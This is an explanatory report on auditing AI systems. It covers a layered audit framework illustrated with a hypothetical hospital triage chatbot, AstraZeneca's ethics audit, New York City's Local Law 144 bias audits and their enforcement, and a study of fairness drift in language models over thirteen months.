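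The auditors next do an impact audit, which looks only at the chatbot's effects on different groups of people, not at its design or purpose. Before release, they can run the chatbot in a sandbox, a test environment that imitates the real one. They might feed it 500 old cases and compare its advice with what turned out to be wrong with each patient.

### Faults that only an application audit can find

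The chatbot passes and opens to patients in September. By January, four things have gone wrong:

- The hospital's engineers had instructed the model not to send people to the emergency department unnecessarily, and it now tells some patients with mild chest pain to rest.
- Some older patients having a heart attack write that they have "a bit of indigestion". The 500 old cases did not reveal the problem because nurses had written them up in medical language.
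- The nurses who review the advice have come to trust it and approve most cases within seconds.
- The hospital closed its walk-in clinic in December, but the chatbot still sends people there.

The governance and model auditors could not have found these faults, because they never saw the hospital's instructions, patients, nurses or clinic. The application auditors could have found the bad instruction before release, but only if they had asked to see it. Mökander and colleagues think queries are usually enough for an application audit. Here, queries might show that the chatbot recommends emergency care too rarely, but not why. The nurses formed their habits and the clinic closed after the release, so only an ex post audit could find these problems.

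The auditors can find some of the faults in the chatbot's logs and others by interviewing and observing staff, and patients can report more. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes gathering reports from individual users and analysing them together. A single report of a heart attack after the chatbot recommended rest could be an isolated case, but 30 such reports, nearly all from people over 70, would suggest a pattern. Earlier research on audits by users consisted mainly of small case studies, and it was often hard to interpret the feedback and get somebody to act on it.

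The application auditors' logs should also go back to the developer, who can use them to improve the model and correct its documentation. The governance auditors are responsible for checking that the developer has a procedure for this. In the example, nobody reads the error reports, so the next hospital to use the model may have to discover the indigestion problem itself.

### Why the authors want continuous audits

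Mökander and colleagues call most existing AI audits snapshots, because they take place once or at intervals. They argue that snapshots can't provide meaningful assurance about language models, because some models keep learning after release and large ones can show abilities that nobody predicted. The point about learning has limited force because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a model stops learning once its developer freezes it. They also give a stronger reason, which is drift, as happened when the nurses and the clinic changed while the model stayed the same.

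A program can do much of the continuous work by checking outputs and alerting staff, or intervening, when they leave a set range. The hospital could require that fewer than 2% of the patients whom the chatbot tells to rest arrive at the emergency department within two days. This works like one of Brundage and colleagues' validity conditions, except that a computer checks it every day. (Telling a real increase from chance takes some statistics.)

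Accountants have discussed continuous auditing since 1989. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, define the AI version as a "(nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that automatically checks an AI system against relevant norms and standards. They scored existing tools and frameworks for auditing AI on six criteria and found few directly suitable. They consider three of the criteria essential to continuous auditing, which are that it happens in real time, repeats regularly and runs automatically. Only eight of the 38 entries in their table meet all three.

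Established guidance also lacks procedures for auditing AI systems continuously. In *Keeping AI in Check*, Brackmann finds no such procedures in COBIT, a framework for managing information technology, or in ISO 19011:2018, the international guidelines for auditing management systems.

Continuous auditing also conflicts with the demand for independent auditors. It requires constant access to the system, so Minkkinen and colleagues think it suits a company's internal auditors best, whereas Mökander and colleagues want outsiders in every layer. The hospital could compromise by letting its own staff run the monitoring program while an outside auditor regularly checks that the program works and that somebody responds to its alerts. But if nobody understands the monitoring program, it needs its own audit, and so does any program that performs that audit. Minkkinen and colleagues recommend keeping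 monitoring programs simple and transparent.

A more serious weakness is that Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for developers but use application audits "more selectively". Only application audits are continuous, and only they could have found the hospital's four faults. The framework also exempts companies that build products on a model from governance audits, because there are too many such companies. The hospital could therefore escape outside scrutiny altogether. A triage chatbot should have an application audit, although limiting these audits makes sense for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

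### The AstraZeneca audit

AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company based in Cambridge, England, had more than 76,000 employees in 2020. It uses AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 it published ethics principles for its use of data and AI. The principles cover privacy and security, transparency, fairness, accountability and benefit to people. In the last quarter of 2021, an outside firm audited how well the company was following them.

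The fullest account of the AstraZeneca audit is Mökander's doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023). It is based on a year of observation inside the company and interviews with 18 people, including managers and software developers. A confidentiality agreement prevents Mökander from naming the audit firm. Mökander discloses that AstraZeneca funded the doctorate.

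AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit. The outside auditors reviewed the company's overall governance of AI, then looked more closely at selected projects. They interviewed decision-makers and read samples of documentation, but did not inspect source code or data sets or test any model. One employee complained, "I don't see what this has to do with AI". The auditors preferred open-ended questions to a checklist, and Mökander thought the most productive moments came when they debated with AstraZeneca's experts how to measure something like fairness.

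The audit was for AstraZeneca's own decision-makers, and Mökander describes the process but not the auditors' verdict on each project. The audit did show that different parts of the company understood risk differently, and that some employees had still not heard of the document that turned the principles into rules. The approaching audit also led managers to start discussing the principles with their teams, and departments set up controls so that they would have something to show. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024) adds that the audit gave the company valuable feedback on its governance, though several of the paper's authors worked at AstraZeneca.

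The three-layer framework was published in 2023, more than a year after the AstraZeneca audit, so the audit did not test it. The audit most resembles a governance audit, but under the framework those are only for developers of general models, and AstraZeneca was building and buying AI for its own use. If anything, the case shows that a large company outside that group can undergo a governance audit.

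### The practical obstacles

AstraZeneca first had to decide what counted as AI. The internal audit department feared that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years. One manager insisted that "We are not doing any AI projects", only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. The company settled the matter with a list of examples. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis.

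This was a sensible way to help a manager decide about a particular project. But it did not produce an inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors relied on the departments to identify projects for closer review. An auditee that helps choose the sample can leave out its weakest projects, even without meaning to.

Standards also varied between departments. The research department built many of its own systems, had a central office for data and worried mostly about patients. The commercial department relied on analytics software and outside partners and worried about money and contracts. Mökander suggests using the same procedures throughout a company to check legal compliance, but adapting the open-ended questions about risk to each department.

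Systems from outside suppliers were harder to audit. When the auditors asked about the training data for one system, an employee answered, "We don't have access to that data". Mökander warns that if external systems face looser rules, departments may outsource their riskiest projects, and recommends adding ethical criteria to purchasing decisions. A report from the kind of model audit described in the three-layer framework could have answered at least part of the auditors' question about the supplier's system.

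The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours, the equivalent of three or four people working full-time. Mökander calls it "relatively light-touch", since nobody tested a model. To justify the expense, the thesis cites an estimate that fixing a software bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design. That estimate supports early checks in general more than it supports this audit, in which nobody examined any code. A small company could hardly spare 2,000 hours, and even AstraZeneca could not repeat the audit every month, so continuous auditing would have to be largely automatic.

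Finally, AstraZeneca struggled to measure progress. Researchers have compiled more than 20 measures of fairness, and any of them can lose its value once people try to improve their score on it. AstraZeneca's auditors checked whether teams followed good software development practice and had suitable safeguards. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, those checks don't show how the resulting systems treat people.

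### Do such audits reduce harm?

The main objection to both the framework and the AstraZeneca audit is that there is little evidence that such audits reduce harm. Mökander and his colleagues largely concede this. Mökander chose not to measure how the audit affected AstraZeneca's AI systems, and he concludes that an audit of processes alone cannot support verifiable claims about how self-learning systems affect people over time. In his thesis, he also lists seven properties of a good audit, such as being continuous and leading to redesign, but he calls them "theoretical propositions, not empirically established facts". He and his colleagues likewise say that research has not yet shown whether the various proposals for governing language models work.

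Older kinds of audit offer only limited reassurance. Mökander cites the history of food safety, where audits can reduce the risk of incidents but never eliminate it, and warns that safety audits can become box-ticking and create a false sense of security.

Some later publications are more encouraging. Verma and colleagues describe how Twitter, after outsiders criticised the way its software cropped images, largely stopped using the software for previews, released the code and held a contest to find biases in it. In the Netherlands, outside auditors showed that an algorithm the government's education agency had used since 2012 to help check student grants discriminated, which led to redress for the people affected. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites a review by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who found that audits outside academia often lead to significant sanctions and changes. Its example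 is the British data protection regulator's fine on TikTok for misusing children's data.

These cases show that outside scrutiny can change what organisations do, but they are poor evidence that audits like AstraZeneca's can do the same. The investigators examined how organisations had treated people as well as their paperwork, and the public learned what they found. AstraZeneca's auditors relied mainly on what the company told them, and *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) lists the difficulty of verifying self-reported information as a known obstacle to AI audits. Mökander and colleagues argue that audits work best when auditors and developers collaborate. The Dutch case partly supports this, since the auditors needed access to the agency's data, but Twitter changed course because of public criticism.

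The published record also makes outside scrutiny look more effective than it is, because outside investigations that change nothing attract little attention. Most AI audits are internal, as Verma and colleagues point out, and the record understates their effect because the public may never hear about the harm they prevent.

An audit can also make things worse by letting a powerful organisation appear accountable without being so, which *Can AI be Accountable?* calls "audit-washing". According to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, a badly designed auditing standard can contribute to this by lending credibility to audits that arguably comply with it but fail to achieve what its creators intended. A better standard would help, but somebody still has to notice when an audit is inadequate and be able to act.

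Mökander and colleagues explicitly leave open who should do the audits and how to ensure that anyone acts on the results. They list five possible kinds of auditor: private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profit organisations and international organisations. Private firms have a reason to innovate but depend on the goodwill of the companies they audit. The 2023 version adds that a government agency could be more uniform and independent but might be slower and hold back innovation. Leaving the choice open lets different countries and industries adopt the framework, but the framework then lacks the publicity and penalties that got results at Twitter and TikTok. If the hospital's auditors discovered in January that nurses were approving advice within seconds, the framework would not oblige the hospital to change anything.

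## New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, bans employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Like the three-layer framework, however, the law does not require anyone to act on the auditor's findings.

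### Which tools the law covers

A hypothetical hotel company in Manhattan hires receptionists using software that reads résumés and scores each applicant. Whether the law applies depends on how the software works and how much weight the company gives the score.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to software that makes predictions about people or sorts them into groups, and that uses a computer to decide, at least partly, which inputs matter and how much. The hotel would not need an audit for a points system that a manager had written by hand, with five points for each year at a front desk, or for a program that only transcribes interviews.

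The score must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rule, it does so if the hotel considers nothing else, if the score counts for more than any other criterion, or if the hotel uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If the score makes up 40% of the decision and an interview and references make up 30% each, the law applies. If the hotel then raises the interview to 40% and lowers the references to 20%, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion and the law stops applying, even though the software still scores applicants the same way.

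The law covers screening at any stage, not only the final decision, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). But it only protects people who have applied for a specific job. Software that searches a résumé database and picks whom to invite is exempt, even though it can exclude people just as effectively.

PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, submitted while the department was drafting its rule, criticised the definition of a covered tool as too narrow.

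### What the employer has to do

The hotel, not the software's seller, is responsible for ensuring that an audit has taken place. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the hotel or the seller or have a financial interest in either. Auditors don't need a licence, and DCWP keeps no list of approved ones. The seller can arrange an audit of its own product and share the results with customers, so the hotel may never speak to the auditor.

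Before using the tool, the hotel must publish a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the hotel must also tell applicants who live in the city that it uses such a tool and which qualities the tool assesses. A general notice on the website is enough.

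The notice has to explain how an applicant can ask for a different selection process, but the rule does not require the hotel to provide one. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, overstates this when it describes a right to "opt out" of the software.

The fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, according to the law as published on intro.nyc, a website for city legislation. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. If the hotel used an unaudited tool on 250 days, it could owe as much as $374,000 for the missing audit alone. A fine that large would hurt a single hotel, but the hotel would face it only if somebody noticed the violations.

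### The impact ratio

The compulsory part of the audit is a short calculation. For a tool that selects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio. If the hotel's software selects 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the ratio for women is:

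40% ÷ 50% = 0.8

The group with the highest selection rate always has a ratio of 1. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, because a tool can treat women and Black applicants reasonably well on average and still treat Black women badly.

DCWP includes a worked example with about 2,600 applicants. Women have a ratio of 0.979, and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84. Native American women, however, have a ratio of 0.789. Only 17 applied, and the software selected seven. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been about 0.90.

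The auditor could also have left this ratio out, because the rule lets auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary would still have to give the group's numbers and the auditor's reason for excluding it. The exemption makes statistical sense, but it leaves the smallest groups with either an unstable ratio or none.

### The four-fifths rule

American employers and regulators have long used the four-fifths rule to decide whether a ratio is too low. The rule comes from federal guidelines adopted in 1978, under which a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A practice has adverse impact if it looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage. The hotel's ratio of 0.8 is exactly four fifths, so it meets the rule.

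The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. An employer with a lower ratio may be able to show that its test measures something the job requires, and a higher ratio does not prove that the employer has treated everyone lawfully. Dividing the two rates can also lead to a different verdict than subtracting them. The lender in the first example approved 62% of men and 55% of women. Its ratio of 0.89 is above four fifths, but its gap of seven percentage points exceeds the lender's own limit of five.

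Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. DCWP's rule cites the section of the federal guidelines that contains the four-fifths rule, but only to explain how to calculate the ratio. In another of the rule's examples, an employer uses software to score applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the software without violating Local Law 144, because the law, according to DCWP, "does not require any specific actions based on the results".

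The employer might still be violating anti-discrimination law, which the City Commission on Human Rights enforces, and a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.33 in a complaint. The audit law does not itself prohibit discrimination, so it relies on publicity and other laws to address it.

Lam and colleagues use Local Law 144 to illustrate what they call a criterion audit, which checks a company against set criteria. Because the law sets no minimum ratio, a company could meet its requirements with a ratio of 0.33, provided that it had the ratio calculated properly and published it. A job applicant who reads that a tool has "passed its bias audit" probably won't realize that a tool can pass with a ratio that low.

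In comments that DCWP published, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asked the department to clarify what counted as an adequate audit. It pointed out that the law defined the impact ratio but not the procedures that would show whether an auditor had done the work correctly.

A fixed calculation is cheap, and two competent auditors with the same data should get the same answer. It also works like a shared standard, because every employer has to publish the same kind of figure. But a tool can do well on this figure and still be unfair.

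### What the ratio misses

Some tools score every applicant instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor compares scoring rates, meaning the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This comparison doesn't account for how far above the median people score. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the hotel, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the rates are equal. But if those 50 men all score above 85 and those 50 women score between 55 and 65, and the hotel interviews the 20 highest scorers, it will interview only men.

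Missing data are a more common problem. PYMNTS reports that employers lack race and gender data for most job applicants, and that many do not track this information at all. DCWP does not let auditors infer an applicant's sex or ethnicity, for example from a name. Auditors must leave applicants with missing data out of the calculation and state how many there were. If only 300 of the hotel's 2,000 applicants give their sex and ethnicity, the published ratio covers 15% of applicants, and those 300 may well differ from the rest.

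An auditor who has too little real data can use test data instead. DCWP has set no requirements for test data and lets auditors decide how much real data is enough. It seems inconsistent to forbid careful estimates about real applicants while accepting artificial data of any quality, although the summary must explain where the data came from.

The audit does not have to cover age or disability. Software that scores recorded interviews might mark down applicants who stutter, and software trained on data from a young workforce might score young applicants higher. The hotel could still publish excellent ratios for sex and race.

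The rule also allows several employers to pool their data. This helps small employers, which may not hire enough people for a meaningful calculation, but it can hide what happens at one of them. Suppose the hotel and a large retailer use the same software:

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Hotel | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 |
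| Both together | 550 of 1,100 | 525 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

The hotel can lawfully publish the ratio of 0.95, as long as it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the software. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same type of job. The city could fix much of this by requiring each employer that has enough data to publish its own ratio next to the pooled one.

The ratio also doesn't measure how well the software chooses receptionists. A program that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 for every large group. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) note that even some auditors who have done this work argue that the audits are not holistic evaluations of hiring tools.

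Lastly, the audit's validity depends only on its date, and the rule has no provision for software updates. If the seller retrains the software the day after the audit, the hotel can arguably rely on the old result for the rest of the year, even if that result quickly goes out of date.

### Why silence does not prove a breach

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Wright and colleagues explain that the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were not necessarily breaking the law, because an employer may not use hiring software, or may use it and give an interview equal weight. Outsiders can't tell these employers from the ones that are ignoring the law, a situation they call "null compliance".

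Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had also led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it.

New York City employers decide for themselves whether the audit law covers them and do not have to tell anyone how they decided. The EU AI Act handles this better, since a provider that exempts its own hiring software must at least record its reasons and register the system. If New York required each employer to file one page saying which software it used and how much the software's score counted in hiring decisions, a missing audit would be much easier to interpret.

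Gerchick and colleagues instead collected every audit they could find that was public by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American companies by revenue, had one. By then, the law had been enforced for 16 months, so the low count in *Null Compliance* was probably not just because employers needed more time.

Nearly all of the audits in *Null Compliance* reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair by this measure. But an employer can see its results before publishing them, and one with a ratio of 0.6 has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its software. It might also stop using the software, which would be a success for the law that a search of websites couldn't detect.

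Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the city's law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed, and people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they suggest that some of the law's weaknesses arise before an employer has a result to publish.

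### The state's audit of the city

DCWP is better placed than researchers to find out whether an employer is covered, because it can investigate. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and judged its enforcement "ineffective".

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells AI audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, describe the state's audit in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The state's auditors interviewed officials at three city agencies, read the department's procedures, and made test calls to 311, the city's phone line for information and complaints. They also re-examined 32 companies whose published bias audits the department had already reviewed.

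The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of those who conducted them, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, although both were available.

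The 17 violations are potential rather than confirmed, and one company may account for several. The 32 companies are also an unusual group. Their names came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed employers with published audits, so all of them had at least tried to comply. The comparison is good evidence that the department's reviews were superficial, but it doesn't show how many of the employers that posted nothing were breaking the law.

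A complaint system is least likely to catch those employers. DCWP asks people who complain to include the name and type of the tool and any notice they received. An applicant the hotel never notified could not know the tool's name, or even that software had scored the application. Complaints that people did make often failed to reach the department. Three quarters of the state's test calls never got there, and an operator advised one caller to complain to the employer.

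According to Timko and Schmidt, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked for non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, monitor whether companies repeat their audits every year, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

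However, the department refused to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the state's auditors had found. These were arguably the most important recommendations, because handling complaints better does little about employers that nobody reports.

### What changed in 2026

The rule appears unchanged since 2023. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers July 2026 to June 2027, lists no planned rules on hiring software. In August 2026, the department's web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment and still said enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

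The department's leadership and budget have changed much more. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The law firm WilmerHale's November briefing, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. The department also has a new research and analytics division for data-heavy investigations. The briefing names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

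The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine has also stressed enforcing existing laws in setting out the city's AI strategy. If the department applies this approach to Local Law 144, it could ask employers directly what software they use and how much the score counts, information that Wright and colleagues lacked. The extra staff should also weaken the department's earlier argument that it lacked the resources to look for violations itself.

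New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. Most of the evidence so far is about whether employers published the right documents, and very little is about whether the audits have changed who gets hired or promoted.

In May 2026 council member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside the department. Hoodline (2026) reports that supporters see the bill as a way to address gaps in enforcing Local Law 144. The office would run an online portal for complaints about AI in hiring, housing and credit, and publish advice for consumers. A working portal would improve on a phone line that misdirected most of the state's test calls, but applicants who never received a notice would still have little reason to use it.

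## One fairness audit repeated over thirteen months

New York employers can rely on a bias audit for a year, which makes sense only if the software behaves much the same all year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026), of the Technical University of Munich, tested whether that holds for language models that companies rent from a provider. He ran the same fairness audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. The models kept favouring the same kind of person, but by different amounts and in different ways. Most of the models in the first audit were no longer available for the second.

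### The experiment

The method resembles the 2004 experiment with invented résumés. Each model received a prompt to act as an experienced venture capitalist and a short pitch for a language-learning app. It then had to decide whether to invest and give an amount in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

Facchini used 36 names, three female and three male for each of six origins (White American, Latinx, Han Chinese, Kurdish, French and Roma). Pairing each name with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and a less prestigious one from each of the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology) produced 216 founders. Because language models often give different answers to the same question, each model evaluated each founder 25 times, or 5,400 calls per run. Facchini tested four models in the first wave and six in the second. In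 the third, six models evaluated six different pitches each, for a total of 248,400 calls across the three waves.

The main result is the elite premium, the extra money a model gives to founders from elite universities. Facchini does not claim that this premium is unfair, since a degree may reveal something about a founder and the law does not treat graduates of less elite universities, such as Sussex, as a protected group. The premium was useful because it was large and every model had it, so a change would be easier to distinguish from chance.

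Facchini measures the premium with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual amounts are spread:

d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) ÷ standard deviation

In September 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than founders from other universities. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so the effect size d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, was 0.47. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the amounts followed a bell curve, about 68% of elite founders would have received more than the average founder from the other universities, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

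### One model, a year apart

Only gpt-4.1 was still available under its old name in September 2026. The prompts were exactly the same. The elite premium had fallen from d = 0.47 to 0.37, or from €16,950 to €12,966. An advantage for French over White American names (d = 0.30) had disappeared. The penalty for having studied in China instead of the United States had shrunk by 60%, and the penalty for having studied in Britain had shrunk by 79%.

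Facchini tested all nine measured effects together and found that the overall pattern had changed (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). The F statistic compares the size of the changes with the variation expected by chance. If nothing had really changed, a result this extreme would occur about five times in a thousand.

There is good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but the evidence for any single change is much weaker. If each of the 5,400 answers counts as a separate piece of evidence, the fall in the elite premium is statistically significant. But each name appears 150 times in a run, and a model's answers may differ for a particular name for reasons unrelated to sex or origin. A stricter test therefore counts each of the 36 names, not each answer, as one piece of evidence, and corrects for the greater chance of a false positive across nine tests. None of the nine changes is statistically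 significant on this test, and the p-value for the elite premium is 0.585.

The October run, five weeks after the September one, gives some idea of how much the model's results vary over a short period. The elite premium was 0.38, almost the same as in September, so its drop over the year looks large by comparison. For female, Latinx and Kurdish founders, however, the change over the year was less than twice the change over five weeks. One repeat is too few to establish how much variation is normal.

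How much this matters depends on what the auditor claimed. A 2025 report that gpt-4.1 moderately favours elite graduates would still have been accurate a year later, and Facchini's data rule out a change in that premium as large as 0.20. A report that the model favoured French founders would probably have been wrong. A narrow pass is the most fragile conclusion. The lender in the earlier example allowed a gap of five percentage points and passed with four, so a small change in the model could have made it fail.

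Other researchers have seen larger changes in less time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But the provider can switch that name to a newer version at any time, whereas gpt-4.1's full name includes a date and refers to a version that is supposed to stay fixed.

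### The models that disappeared

Facchini could not repeat the audit on the other three models in the same way. Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash, Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service through which Facchini had used it. A fund that had built its screening tool on one of these models would have had to switch, most likely to the same provider's successor, so Facchini audited the successors.

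| Provider | Elite premium, original | Elite premium, successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | d = 0.37 (€12,966) | d = 0.34 (€24,987) |
| Google | d = 0.42 (€32,141) | d = 0.41 (€21,051) |
| DeepSeek | d = 0.24 (€31,421) | d = 0.77 (€75,055) |
| Mistral | d = 0.23 (€24,084) | d = 0.51 (€19,691) |

Both OpenAI figures come from September 2026. The other rows compare an original model in 2025 with its successor in 2026, so they mix the effect of the new model with the effect of a year passing.

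The direction of the bias was stable. Elite founders received more in all 16 runs of the original pitch, and the premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch tested in October. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's newer model, gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini attributes this to providers training their models on similar data, which reflect how investors have treated elite graduates. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

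All four successors differed from their originals in the overall pattern of effects, though only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium passes the strictest correction. Reading d alone can mislead. In the Mistral row, the successor's premium was smaller in euros, but d more than doubled because the standard deviation of the model's offers fell from €106,000 to €39,000.

The original DeepSeek model funded elite founders seven percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. The share of elite founders who got money rose from about 62% to 91%, while the share of the others barely changed. Among founders who did get money, however, the gap in the sums they received shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who had decided in 2025 to compare only those sums would have reported a great improvement.

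### Version drift and product drift

In the loan example, the software stayed the same while the applicants changed. Facchini held the applicants fixed, so the drift had to come from the provider, where it can take two forms. Version drift means the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, such as by changing the hardware, safety filters or default settings. Product drift means the provider retires the model or offers a different one under the same name.

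On 1 July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter, which is version drift. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, which is product drift. Customers who kept using the older name could learn about the switch from Google's changelog, but not from the model's answers.

Facchini does not know what changed gpt-4.1. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company's infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can affect a model's output, so version drift is a reasonable guess. But a silent replacement of the model would look the same from outside. In 2025, Facchini's software did not save the model name returned with each answer, so the evidence that gpt-4.1 produced those answers is the code that requested them.

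Another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, showed the clearest single change while its name stayed the same. Between September and October 2026, its elite premium rose from d = 0.71 to 0.88 and nearly doubled in euros, and this result does pass the stricter test. But part of the October run went much faster than the rest, possibly because the servers were handling requests differently, and Facchini cannot say whether the change was lasting.

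Facchini builds a theory of "evidence anchoring" from these results. It holds that the bias is common to a whole class of models and persists when one replaces another, while the evidence applies only to one model on one date and is no longer valid once the provider makes a change. Facchini acknowledges that the theory and most of the hypotheses came after the first two waves. The data from those waves therefore fit the theory, but that is easier to achieve than a successful prediction. Facchini fixed one prediction before the third wave, that every model would favour elite founders on every pitch, and it held in most cases but not all.

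### Notice periods and remedies

Facchini also read the public documents and terms of the five model providers and Together AI. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before they retire a generally available model, Anthropic promises 60 days, and Together AI gives two to three weeks. Google promises none for its stable versions. In the two cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than its policy stated. Mistral gave three months for mistral-large-2411, and OpenAI gave three months for gpt-4.1, which it plans to shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason.

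Three months is slightly less than the 14 weeks AstraZeneca's auditors needed, but it is plenty for an automated test like Facchini's, since one run of 5,400 calls can take about an hour. Version drift is the harder problem. Facchini found no document recording a version change to gpt-4.1 or Claude Fable 5.1 between the audits, though the results for both had changed. None of the public contracts guarantees a stable model, though large customers may have private agreements that do.

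Facchini proposes three main remedies. Auditors should test a provider's successive models as a class. Every response should come with a record of which version produced it. A change of model should trigger a new audit, and providers should be required to announce changes in advance. In Facchini's reading, the EU AI Act sets no notice period for changes to a model on which another company has built a high-risk system.

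Auditing models as a class is a good way to learn what to look for. A fund that switches to a new model should expect an elite premium until a test shows otherwise. But the premium ranged from d = 0.17 to 0.88 across the runs, so the fund could not use a class audit to determine whether its current model stays within a numerical limit. Version records would have revealed Google's switch, but they would have missed the change in Claude unless they also covered filters and settings, because the model name in Claude's responses was the same in both months.

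Companies can do some of this without waiting for regulators. Facchini advises them to use a fixed model version where the provider offers one, log which model gave each answer, keep the exact prompts, and measure the decision as well as the amount. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids most of the problem, because it decides when the model changes.

### How long a yearly audit stays current

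A simple calculation shows how the interval between audits matters. It is an illustration with an invented rate of change. Suppose a provider changes a model at random moments, twice a year on average, and that every change puts the last audit out of date. The chance that nothing has changed t years after an audit is e^(−2t), where e is about 2.718. Averaged over a year, this comes to:

(1 − e^(−2)) ÷ 2 = 0.43

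A yearly audit would therefore describe the current system about 43% of the time. With quarterly audits, the expected number of changes between audits falls from 2 to 0.5, and the same formula gives (1 − e^(−0.5)) ÷ 0.5, or about 79%.

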